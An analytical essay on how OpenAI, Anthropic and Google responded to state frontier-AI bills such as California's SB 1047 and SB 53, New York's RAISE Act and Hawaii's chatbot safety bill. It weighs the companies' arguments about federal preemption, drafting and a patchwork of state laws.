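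Kwon's main argument was about national security. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction are a matter for federal agencies, which have the expertise, the intelligence and the means to deal with other countries. SB 1047 would have given part of this job to California's attorney general and the new board. Kwon's argument is consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. Whether federal regulation was a realistic alternative is a separate question, and OpenAI has not always insisted on federal regulation. In August 2026, the company was asking California for more regulation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

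He added that states would compete with Washington for scarce experts, weakening both. The numbers involved make this a weak argument. The board would have had nine members, only three of them chosen for expertise in weapons, AI safety or the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The attorney general's office and the agency that housed the board would have needed specialists too, but the bill would have let California use federal work. The state's audit rules and safety guidance would have had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

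Kwon's next concern was a "patchwork of state laws". He argued that one set of federal policies would encourage innovation, help the United States compete with China and let it lead on global standards. This fits Altman's testimony, in which he also favored American leadership and global standards. But it was an odd complaint to make about SB 1047, which would have been the first law of its kind, so there was not yet a patchwork. Kwon could fairly have said that other states would soon follow, but he did not name one. He also did not mention that SB 1047 would have given way to any federal law that preempted it.

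The economic argument is harder to reconcile with Altman's 2023 proposal. Kwon warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The warning about innovation applies even more to Altman's proposal, because waiting for a license is more likely to slow innovation than a company writing its own protocol. A federal license would not have the same effect on people leaving, because a company can leave California more easily than the United States.

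Kwon quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the senior member of her party on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". He also cited Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of the state's congressional delegation, some of whom had urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. These citations show that opposition extended beyond industry, but they don't make the economic prediction more likely.

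Kwon ended by suggesting that states pass laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help to build data centres and power plants. He thought that regulating the most powerful models, like regulating the telephone and the internet, was mainly the federal government's job.

He did not object in the letter to the size of the penalties, the 72-hour deadline, the audits, the shutdown rule or the protection of whistleblowers. He wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind "some of its provisions" but did not say which ones it disliked. OpenAI did not try to reconcile the letter with Altman's testimony by arguing that it had asked for permits and tests and been given lawsuits instead, though that would have been a good argument.

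The part of the third premise about opposition is therefore clearly true. The letter does not show that OpenAI weakened the bill, since Kwon asked for no amendments. Newsom's veto a month later does not show this either, because he received hundreds of bills and many letters about this one, and could have reached his decision without OpenAI.

### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), pointing out that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this as a sign that OpenAI accepted the bill's core requirements (safety evaluations before release and the ability to shut a model down) as reasonable and workable.

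His first point is very nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but he objected to California being in charge of them, not to anything they required. OpenAI also wrote that it shared the concerns in Lofgren's letter to Wiener, in which she said she had reviewed the bill carefully (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A generous reader could treat any detailed criticisms she made as OpenAI's own, but Kwon quoted only her warnings about the economy.

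However, Wiener infers too much from OpenAI's silence about the bill's individual clauses. Someone who thinks a state should not legislate on a subject has no reason to critique each clause of its bill, and not objecting to a clause doesn't mean approving of it. But the silence does show that OpenAI gave legislators no specific objections they could address with amendments. They could have met its main objection only by dropping the frontier safety rules and waiting for Congress.

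Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and noted that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. On national security, he cited two supporters of the bill: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Their support weakens any suggestion that people who work on these threats saw the bill as a danger, but it does not settle whether a state attorney general should enforce rules about those threats.

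Fortune (2024) quoted Wiener calling the idea that companies would flee a "tired argument". He said the bill would apply to any company that did business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office to Texas. The bill's text supports him, since its definition of a developer does not mention where the company is based. He did not address the other possibility Lofgren raised, that companies would keep their models out of California. Doing so would have avoided some of the bill's reach, but companies would have lost their customers in the country's most populous state.

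### The former employees' reply

The former employees' letter followed a day later, addressed to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, backed their accusation of bad faith with answers to Kwon's main arguments:

- The federal bills that OpenAI cited would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
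- Congress had shown that it was unwilling to pass meaningful rules, and if it ever did, it could override California's.
- OpenAI and other developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul.
- OpenAI had made the same threat about leaving over the European Union's AI Act, and no exodus had followed.

The last point refers to a warning Altman gave eight days after he asked for licensing in his Senate testimony. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The drafts of that law differed from his licensing proposal, so his warning did not contradict his testimony, but the episode gave California's legislators grounds to discount a similar warning.

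The point about earlier promises is the most damaging. If OpenAI already tested its models for dangerous capabilities and published how it managed them, a law requiring this should have added little burden. Saunders and Kokotajlo concluded that its opposition raised doubts about how firm the promises were. But a company can fully intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide, after a disaster, whether it took reasonable care. Penalties tied to the cost of training make that a serious worry. Kwon did not offer this defence either.

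They also argued against relying on OpenAI's word, writing that the company had made departing employees choose between their right to criticise it and equity worth millions of dollars, and had released GPT-4 early in India in breach of its own safety procedures. These episodes do not show why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but they help to explain why its former staff cared so much about whistleblower protection, which Kwon's letter did not discuss.

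They then said that Altman himself "has repeatedly called for AI regulation" and now opposed it. Their evidence included a remark that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", which comes from a private email Altman sent to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Private remarks are usually better evidence of sincerity than speeches, but this one is weaker because Altman was trying to interest Musk, who was known to be worried about AI, in a new laboratory. The remark is also too broad for any company to live up to.

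Both writers had left OpenAI before it sent the letter to Wiener, so they could not have seen how the company chose its position. When they wrote that the federal proposals were no substitute for SB 1047 and "OpenAI knows as much", they were inferring a motive. Their comparison with Anthropic is easy to check. Anthropic had named its concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably worth having, whereas OpenAI had, in their words, chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses".

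An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with how the two had described its position, and referred readers to Kwon's letter. Ten days before they wrote, when reporters asked about Kokotajlo's criticisms and the company's treatment of whistleblowers, another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The Markup that company policy protects employees' right to raise issues. Even if that is true, a company can change its own policy, and the bill would have let employees take their concerns to the state. OpenAI did not publicly respond to the point about its earlier commitments.

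### What counts in OpenAI's favour

In the same week, OpenAI backed a different California bill, Assembly member Buffy Wicks's AB 3211, which would have required watermarks or similar labels on AI-generated content. According to a Reuters report in The Star, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024), Kwon wrote to Wicks that such labels could help people tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, which the company thought especially important in an election year.

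OpenAI's support for AB 3211 is a clear counterexample to the broadest form of the charge, that it resisted every specific rule. Altman had told senators in 2023 that it would be "a great policy" to make clear when an image was generated by AI, and OpenAI supported a bill of that kind. It was a state bill, which fits Kwon's list of subjects that states could handle. But OpenAI gave up little by supporting it, because the Assembly had already passed the bill by 62 votes to 0 and the company had been attaching data about their origin to its images since February. The bill never became law. OpenAI's support for it is little evidence of the company's attitude to rules on the safety of the most powerful models, where compliance would cost more.

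The federal bills in Kwon's letter do less to defend OpenAI. He introduced them as part of a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that the company supported. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers and teach students about AI. As he described them, none would require a developer to test a model, publish a plan or report an incident. Support for the first bill is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, because a government that wants to set tests needs people who can run them. But a company could support all three and still oppose every binding rule on frontier models, so they do little to answer the charge.

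Kwon also counted the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order on AI among the federal efforts. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the order, but companies do not sign executive orders. OpenAI had signed the commitments. The difference matters because the commitments were voluntary, and the question was whether OpenAI would accept binding rules.

Its best evidence is an agreement announced on 29 August 2024, the day the state Senate gave SB 1047 its final vote. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release, so that government researchers could test them and suggest improvements. Altman wrote that day that he thought it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. The agreement led the institute and its British counterpart to test o1, an OpenAI model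 built to reason through problems step by step, and they published the results in December.

In one respect, the agreement brought OpenAI closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than SB 1047 would have, because the bill did not provide for government testing before release. It also counts against the accusation of hypocrisy, since OpenAI let outsiders examine its models when no law required it to. But the institute could not stop a release, models did not have to pass any test, and no law would have prevented OpenAI from ending the arrangement. The accusation concerns OpenAI's position on binding rules, which the agreement did not change.

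A year later, OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy California's requirements through federal or international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). This would only spare companies duplicate work if the framework imposed the same duties as state law, but it could let them meet a binding requirement through a voluntary testing agreement like the one from 2024.

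## The reply that bills were badly drafted, and requests for amendments

OpenAI did not ask Wiener to amend SB 1047, because it thought that no state should pass such a bill. Anthropic and Google, by contrast, filed positions that depended on amendments. Their defence was that they wanted rules, but that legislators had written these ones badly.

It is often a good defence. Courts apply the words of a law and not the speech that introduced it, so one loose definition can catch the wrong companies or forbid the wrong thing. The trouble is that nearly every bill has loose definitions, and a company that dislikes a bill for other reasons can usually find one to complain about. Three tests help to tell a drafting complaint from an excuse:

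1. Does the company name the provision it dislikes and offer text to replace it? Legislators can act on a request for 15 days instead of 72 hours. They can do nothing with the word "unworkable".
2. Would the bill still serve its purpose after the change? A company can offer precise replacement text that leaves nothing worth passing.
3. Does the company support the bill once lawmakers have made the change? If it finds new faults whenever lawmakers fix the old ones, the faults were probably not the reason.

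A company's support for a bill after lawmakers amend it is the hardest of these signs to fake. But it can be checked only when lawmakers make the changes the company asked for, and they rarely make all of them.

### Anthropic's fifteen requests

Anthropic presents itself as the frontier company most concerned with safety, so its record on SB 1047 is a hard test of the charge that AI companies call for regulation but oppose specific bills. Its "support if amended" letter of 23 July 2024 went to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before the floor. Anthropic (2024) endorsed what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that large developers should have a safety protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. The company already followed a similar plan and had found it a reasonable burden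 for any developer that could afford to train a covered model, so it could hardly object that safety protocols cost too much.

Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July draft, a developer had to test its model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, and had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. If the developer fell short, the state could sue for large penalties even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its executives had spent months on the company's safety policy, yet staff found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic said that officials who had never built a frontier model might well do worse, and companies would have to comply with their mistakes.

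Anthropic wanted to replace this with deterrence. Each company would decide what to put in its protocol. The state could act before a catastrophe only if a company had no protocol, did not follow it, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to do the damage. Anthropic argued that courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer of a terrorist's laptop, which could not have prevented the attack, but that a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

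The letter contained six major requests and nine minor ones. Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met: penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation |
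| Let courts consider the quality of a protocol when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly met: division abolished, some of its powers moved to another agency |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Not among the complaints in Anthropic's August letter |
| Drop the checks on customers of large computing clusters | Not met |
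| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements about a protocol or a failure to follow it | Not met |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not met |
| Stop expecting fully precise and repeatable test procedures | Not met: records still had to let someone else repeat the tests |
| Remove wording that might have barred outside testing before the developer's own assessment | Met |
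| Remove criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all category | Catch-all kept |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Met, though the attorney general could ask for the full version |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million, without the 10 percent rule |
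| Let courts order a developer to lock away a model's weights instead of deleting them | Not among the complaints in Anthropic's August letter |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Not met |

Anthropic cited section numbers, dollar amounts and deadlines in its requested changes. It described most of the changes instead of drafting them, but they were specific enough that Wiener's staff could have quickly turned them into amendments.

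It is harder to judge whether the bill would still have served its purpose, because the requests differ so much. Wiener could drop the rules on uniform pricing without reducing safety, since they had little to do with catastrophes, and deleting the word "perjury" also changed little.

Narrowing the whistleblower rules would have done real damage. Under Anthropic's version, the bill would not have protected an employee who told the attorney general that they believed a new model could help someone make a pathogen, if the company had followed its own weak protocol. Anthropic feared that broad protection would lead people to leak trade secrets over matters unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the bill already limited that danger by protecting reports to state officials, not to newspapers or competitors. And once the state had given up most of its power to act before harm occurred, it would have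 depended even more on insiders to report problems.

### What the August amendments took out

The biggest loss was the power to penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before they led to harm. If a company's protocol had included no tests for biological weapons, the July text would have let the attorney general sue for penalties straight away. Under the August text, he could have asked a court to order better tests, but could not have sought those penalties before there was harm or an imminent threat. Under Anthropic's own proposal, he could not have challenged the missing tests at all until one of its three exceptions applied, because the company would have decided what its protocol contained.

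Anthropic expected liability to make up for this, because a company that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. But that incentive is weakest for the very large disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion trains a model with a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that does $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so it would be worth spending $500 million on precautions that removed the risk. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million. If it considers only money, it will skip the precautions.

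Anthropic also told Wicks that deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". If the sceptics were wrong, though, most of the harm would fall on other people.

A fair reply is that lawmakers gave up a power that officials could not yet have used well. A penalty for bad precautions helps only if officials can recognise bad precautions, and in 2024 the science of testing models was so new that they might have punished good ones. Developers afraid of penalties might also have kept running state-approved tests even after better ones became available. The amended bill kept court orders and annual audits, so the state could still have acted before a disaster.

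Anthropic influenced the final version of SB 1047. In the TechCrunch report *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) described lawmakers as taking the company's advice, and quoted Wiener saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. Critics therefore have better evidence that the bill was weakened by Anthropic than by OpenAI, which opposed it outright and changed none of its text. Wiener's description also helps Anthropic, since he did not have to call the amendments reasonable.

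### "Likely outweigh"

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024).

Amodei listed three benefits. Companies would have to adopt safety protocols, which some lacked, and tell the truth about them, which nothing yet required. The threat of liability would make them take foreseeable misuse seriously. Companies would also have to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models.

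Amodei's remaining worries were about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency, which inherited some of the abolished division's powers, could set binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". He thought this might produce good standards or distract auditors from safety. He also disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and he noted that lawmakers had not changed the checks on computing customers, the 72-hour deadline or the whistleblower rules. He expected the burden of all this to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

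Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, and nothing in the letter discouraged Newsom from vetoing it and waiting for a better one. A person can prefer that course even if they think a bill is probably a little better than nothing. Many readers still took the letter as an endorsement. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support". Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favoured the bill and drew on its supporters' accounts, wrote that Anthropic had "dithered" and then come out in support.

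Anthropic did not break a promise, because in July it had promised to support the bill if lawmakers made all fifteen changes it requested, and had warned that it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them. Critics complain that this promise committed the company to very little. Legislators almost never accept all fifteen of fifteen requests, so Anthropic could shape the bill without much risk of having to endorse it. A company that wanted the bill to pass could have named the three or four changes that mattered most and promised to support the bill if lawmakers made them.

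The letter still helped the bill. Opponents were warning that SB 1047 would cripple innovation, but Anthropic, which would have had to obey it, told the governor that compliance looked feasible and that its own fears about innovation were "greatly reduced". Amodei also told him that Congress would probably not act in time. A company trying to defeat the bill seems unlikely to have written this. Anthropic became much more favorable to the bill after lawmakers amended it, but stopped just short of supporting it.

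In 2024, Amodei expected serious misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks to become possible in perhaps one to three years. He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in perhaps two to three years, once companies had learned what worked. If both estimates were right, the danger could arrive before the rules. But his timeline also limited how long Anthropic could object that the field was too young for such rules. By the end of 2026, more than two years later, Anthropic can no longer make that objection without explaining why practice has matured more slowly than it expected.

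### Critics outside the frontier companies, and the veto

Some people with no frontier model to protect also criticized SB 1047, and their criticism provides an independent check on whether the bill was badly drafted.

The most serious criticism concerned the thresholds. SB 1047 used computing power and cost to identify dangerous models, and neither measures danger. Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a July 2024 paper that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data and training methods let small models match older, larger ones. Her argument gained support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, less than a tenth of SB 1047's $100 million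 threshold.

Newsom gave this as his main reason for vetoing the bill on 29 September. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

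Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody held the view he professed: opponents had worried that the bill would burden small developers, and supporters had gladly promised that it would not. It suggests that Newsom had listened to wealthy donors in the technology industry, though it points only to connections between them and offers no proof. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom had told an audience at a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, a reason he left out of his veto message.

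Newsom's later conduct is stronger evidence than the speculation about donors. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for the largest developers. If a focus on large models had been a fatal flaw in the earlier bill, it should have stopped him from signing SB 53 too. He may have decided that the flaw was tolerable in a law with lighter duties, but that would mean the weight of the duties was at least part of the problem with the earlier bill.

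The veto also does little to vindicate the companies. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered too few models, whereas Anthropic had asked that officials be allowed only to raise the thresholds, which would have made the bill cover fewer. None of Anthropic's proposed amendments would have addressed his stated objection.

A second group of critics feared the bill would harm open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Astral Codex Ten calls this false, and adds that Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which fought the bill. Li's critics are right about the switch in the final text, which required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled.

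The bill would still have made releasing weights riskier. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model would not cause critical harm, and anyone who downloads a model can strip its safeguards. Responsibility for a modified version would have passed to someone else only if they had spent heavily on fine-tuning it. Before each release, a company such as Meta would have had to consider what strangers might later do with the model. Whether that is a drafting error depends on one's view of open weights. If a downloadable model could help someone kill thousands of people, the bill would have worked as Wiener intended.

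The phrase "reasonable care", which lawmakers substituted for "reasonable assurance" in August, is easier to defend. It is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and Anthropic described the bill as clarifying duties that developers might already owe. Its vagueness is a drawback in a new field, where companies have no settled practice for how much testing is enough and a jury might decide only after a disaster. But a more exact standard would have required the state to prescribe tests, which the companies had already objected to.

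In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress who had urged a veto acknowledged that the August amendments added flexibility and clarity, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The thresholds and the treatment of open weights were part of that construct. They were choices about whom to regulate, so clearer wording would not have satisfied someone who rejected them.

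### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In September 2025, days before the final votes, Anthropic supported SB 53, a bill closer to what it wanted. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

Wiener's SB 53 included much of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, such as freedom for companies to choose the contents of their safety frameworks, penalties for ignoring those frameworks or misleading the public, and a longer deadline for most incident reports. The bill came close to meeting Anthropic's stated conditions for supporting a California law, and the company gave it a plain endorsement. This is good evidence that Anthropic's complaints about SB 1047 were sincere.

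SB 53 is also evidence of how much lighter a bill had to become. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic called three features essential to any frontier AI law, including a hard incentive to make safety plans effective. The company warned that without this incentive, developers could announce very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own rules, but a company can avoid the fine by writing weak rules. The law also lacks the shared liability for catastrophes that was central to Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Anthropic endorsed it anyway. The company may have judged that half of its programme was better than none, which is a respectable reason, but the missing provisions were the ones that could have cost it serious money.

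Anthropic's description of SB 1047 also became more critical. In 2024 Amodei told Newsom that each company would decide the details of its protocol, and presented this flexibility as a strength. A year later the company criticized the same bill for its prescriptive mandates. Some provisions were prescriptive, such as the requirement to be able to shut a model down, but the core of the final bill was not.

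In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changes. In July 2024, it had wanted to drop a proposed body that would have done much of that updating.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, just after the legislature had passed it, but said the company had no official position. He thought some definitions were too broad, 72 hours was too little time to report incidents, and developers might not get a chance to correct a fault before the state penalised them. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies.

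The complaint about the deadline repeated what Anthropic had told California a year earlier, which suggests that it was not invented to oppose this bill. The warning about smaller companies was much weaker, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill, replied that the warning missed the mark because he had written the bill to leave smaller companies out.

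Hochul's negotiations cut the maximum penalties to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic welcomed the result in December. So the deadline had never been decisive, and legislators elsewhere can reasonably expect the company to complain about such a deadline and then accept it.

### Google's conditions

Google's position on SB 1047, "oppose unless amended," was somewhat more hostile than Anthropic's. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. It continued to oppose the bill after the August amendments, which had changed Anthropic's assessment. Google was entitled to object to other provisions, but Wiener gained nothing from the company by compromising.

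Google's role in state chatbot laws is a harder case because the company was officially a supporter. Early in 2026, legislators in six states introduced similar bills on chatbot safety, mostly to protect children. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that Google voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that the bills in every state but Georgia exempted chatbots housed within another service. Critics suspected that the industry had supplied a common text. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. An executive of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, said he had seen no model bill, although Google was "consistent on what they want to see". It is therefore unproven who wrote the first draft, but there is a record of what Google asked for in Hawaii.

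Hawaii's SB 3001 required chatbot operators to tell users that they were talking to a machine, respond properly to talk of suicide, and protect children from sexual content and manipulation. At the first hearing, in February, Google testified in support and proposed a page and a half of amendments. Several would have narrowed the bill by removing a clause that Google read as letting individuals sue, covering only people logged in to an account, and excluding systems built into other applications from the definition of a chatbot. *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), from the same hearing, also supported the bill's intent but asked for changes that would have broadened it, including limits on the data that companies could collect.

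Google gave a sensible reason for the change in the definition. People don't need an hourly reminder that AI is not human when they use Google Maps, which suggests places to visit with generative AI, or when they use Gemini to summarise long documents in Google Docs.

By March the bill exempted voice assistants on consumer devices and any chatbot built into a program that was not itself a conversational AI service. Google and the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026) both supported this version. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, pointed out to the committee that the exemption would cover far more than maps. Snapchat's My AI and the Meta AI assistant in Instagram are features of social media apps, and teenagers talk to them as friends. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, testified that Gemini would be exempt too,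 which was only partly true. Gemini in Docs or on a smart speaker would probably have been exempt, but the exemption for built-in features would not have covered the stand-alone Gemini app, which is a conversational service.

The committee deleted the exemptions and added limits on manipulating children. The limits covered techniques intended to make a child emotionally dependent, such as simulated exclusivity or pressure to keep talking. On 1 April, Google again testified "in support" of the bill, but asked the next committee to restore the exemptions and delete the subparagraph containing the new limits. It gave no reason for deleting the subparagraph and offered no replacement text. In the same testimony, it praised the bill for guarding against chatbots that simulate romantic relationships with minors, one of the subjects of that subparagraph.

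The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General also had doubts about such limits. In February it advised deleting an earlier set as vague and open to challenge under the First Amendment, and suggested narrower wording. By April it accepted most of the new text. Its *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026) recommended removing one redundant line and supplied definitions for "emotional dependency" and three other terms, changes meant to clarify the provision and keep it in the bill.

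The exemption could also have been narrower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* to the state's chatbot bill would have exempted built-in features only if their designers had not made them to simulate companionship and they were not part of a social media platform. Maps and Docs would have qualified, but not My AI. Google's text went well beyond the problem the company had described.

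The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 July, gave Google much of what it wanted without restoring the exemptions. The law covers only an "AI companion", a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never asks such questions may fall outside the law, whatever product it is part of, while a companion inside a social media app is covered if it does all three. The law protects only people with an account or profile and creates no right for individuals to sue. Its requirement for screen-time management tools uses almost the same wording that Google had proposed. The legislature did not grant Google's requests for a year's delay before the law took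 effect or for reminders every three hours instead of every hour, although operators can avoid the hourly reminders by displaying a permanent notice.

On paper, Google behaved better than Anthropic had over SB 1047. It named provisions, proposed wording for many of them and supported the bill at every stage, even after a committee had rejected the exemptions it wanted. But a company gives up little by supporting a bill while asking to exempt its own products, and a legislator who looked only at registered positions would have counted Google as a supporter of the limits on manipulation that it was trying to delete.

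## The reply that differing state laws would conflict

Even a well-drafted state law can cause problems if other states' laws differ from it. A company that offers one model nationwide can't easily build a separate version for each state, so it may have to follow every state's rules at once. OpenAI has raised this objection to state bills since 2024. It proposes harmonization, which means making the rules of different jurisdictions compatible so that a company can satisfy them all in the same way.

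### Three meanings of harmonization

People who call for consistent state laws can mean three different arrangements, which are easier to tell apart with driving licences than with AI. Under matching, every state would set the same eye test and use the same form. Under recognition, Ohio would accept a Texas licence even though Ohio's own test was different. Under a ceiling, Congress would forbid any state to demand more of drivers than Texas does.

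Of the ways to reduce conflict between state laws, only a ceiling limits how strict the rules can be. States can instead adopt matching rules, at either a high or a low standard. They can also recognise each other's licences on conditions. Ohio, for example, can refuse to recognise a Texas licence unless the Texas test is as hard as its own.

Matching and recognition can still lower standards in practice. According to Willkie (2025), the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and contains no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brought the law closer to California's and may make it easier for developers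 to comply in both states. New York was not obliged to drop the ban, but matching California meant dropping it because California had no equivalent. Recognition lowers standards if a state accepts a weaker substitute for its own rule.

Legislators need to know whether a company that asks for harmonization wants the same forms in every state or a limit on what any state can require.

### The argument, premise by premise

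The case against a patchwork of state laws has four premises:

1. Many states will pass laws on frontier AI.
2. Those laws will differ.
3. The differences will be costly.
4. The cost will outweigh any safety the differences add.

To support the first premise, companies usually cite the number of bills. OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork made from "some subset" of the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports fewer than 200 AI bills for 2023, more than 600 for 2024 and 1,200 for 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states for 2026.

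Most of these bills failed, and most had little to do with the companies that build AI. The largest group in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, 223 bills, concerned public-sector governance. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) reported that states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. Estimates of how many bills would affect business vary widely with the definition. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a count of 589 bills on the private sector in 2025, whereas the Consumer Federation of America (2025) preferred a tracker limited to bills that apply only to private organisations and apply to them generally. That tracker listed 56 bills in July 2025, six of which had passed.

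Very few state AI laws concern frontier safety. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws enacted in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Of those 268 laws, only California's and New York's required frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois enacted similar requirements five days after the count ended. Connecticut adopted only one frontier safety measure, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

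The first premise is therefore true of AI in general but weak for frontier safety, at least so far. It could become stronger, since Massachusetts is considering a frontier bill. A handful of large states would be enough to cause a problem, because no frontier company will give up its customers in California, New York and Illinois.

### Could one compliance programme satisfy three states?

The final New York act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share long passages word for word with California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both use SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

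| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | What would satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened | One report within 72 hours, sent to each state |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | One report within 24 hours, sent to the right authorities |
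| Hire an independent auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | One audit a year that meets Illinois's standard |
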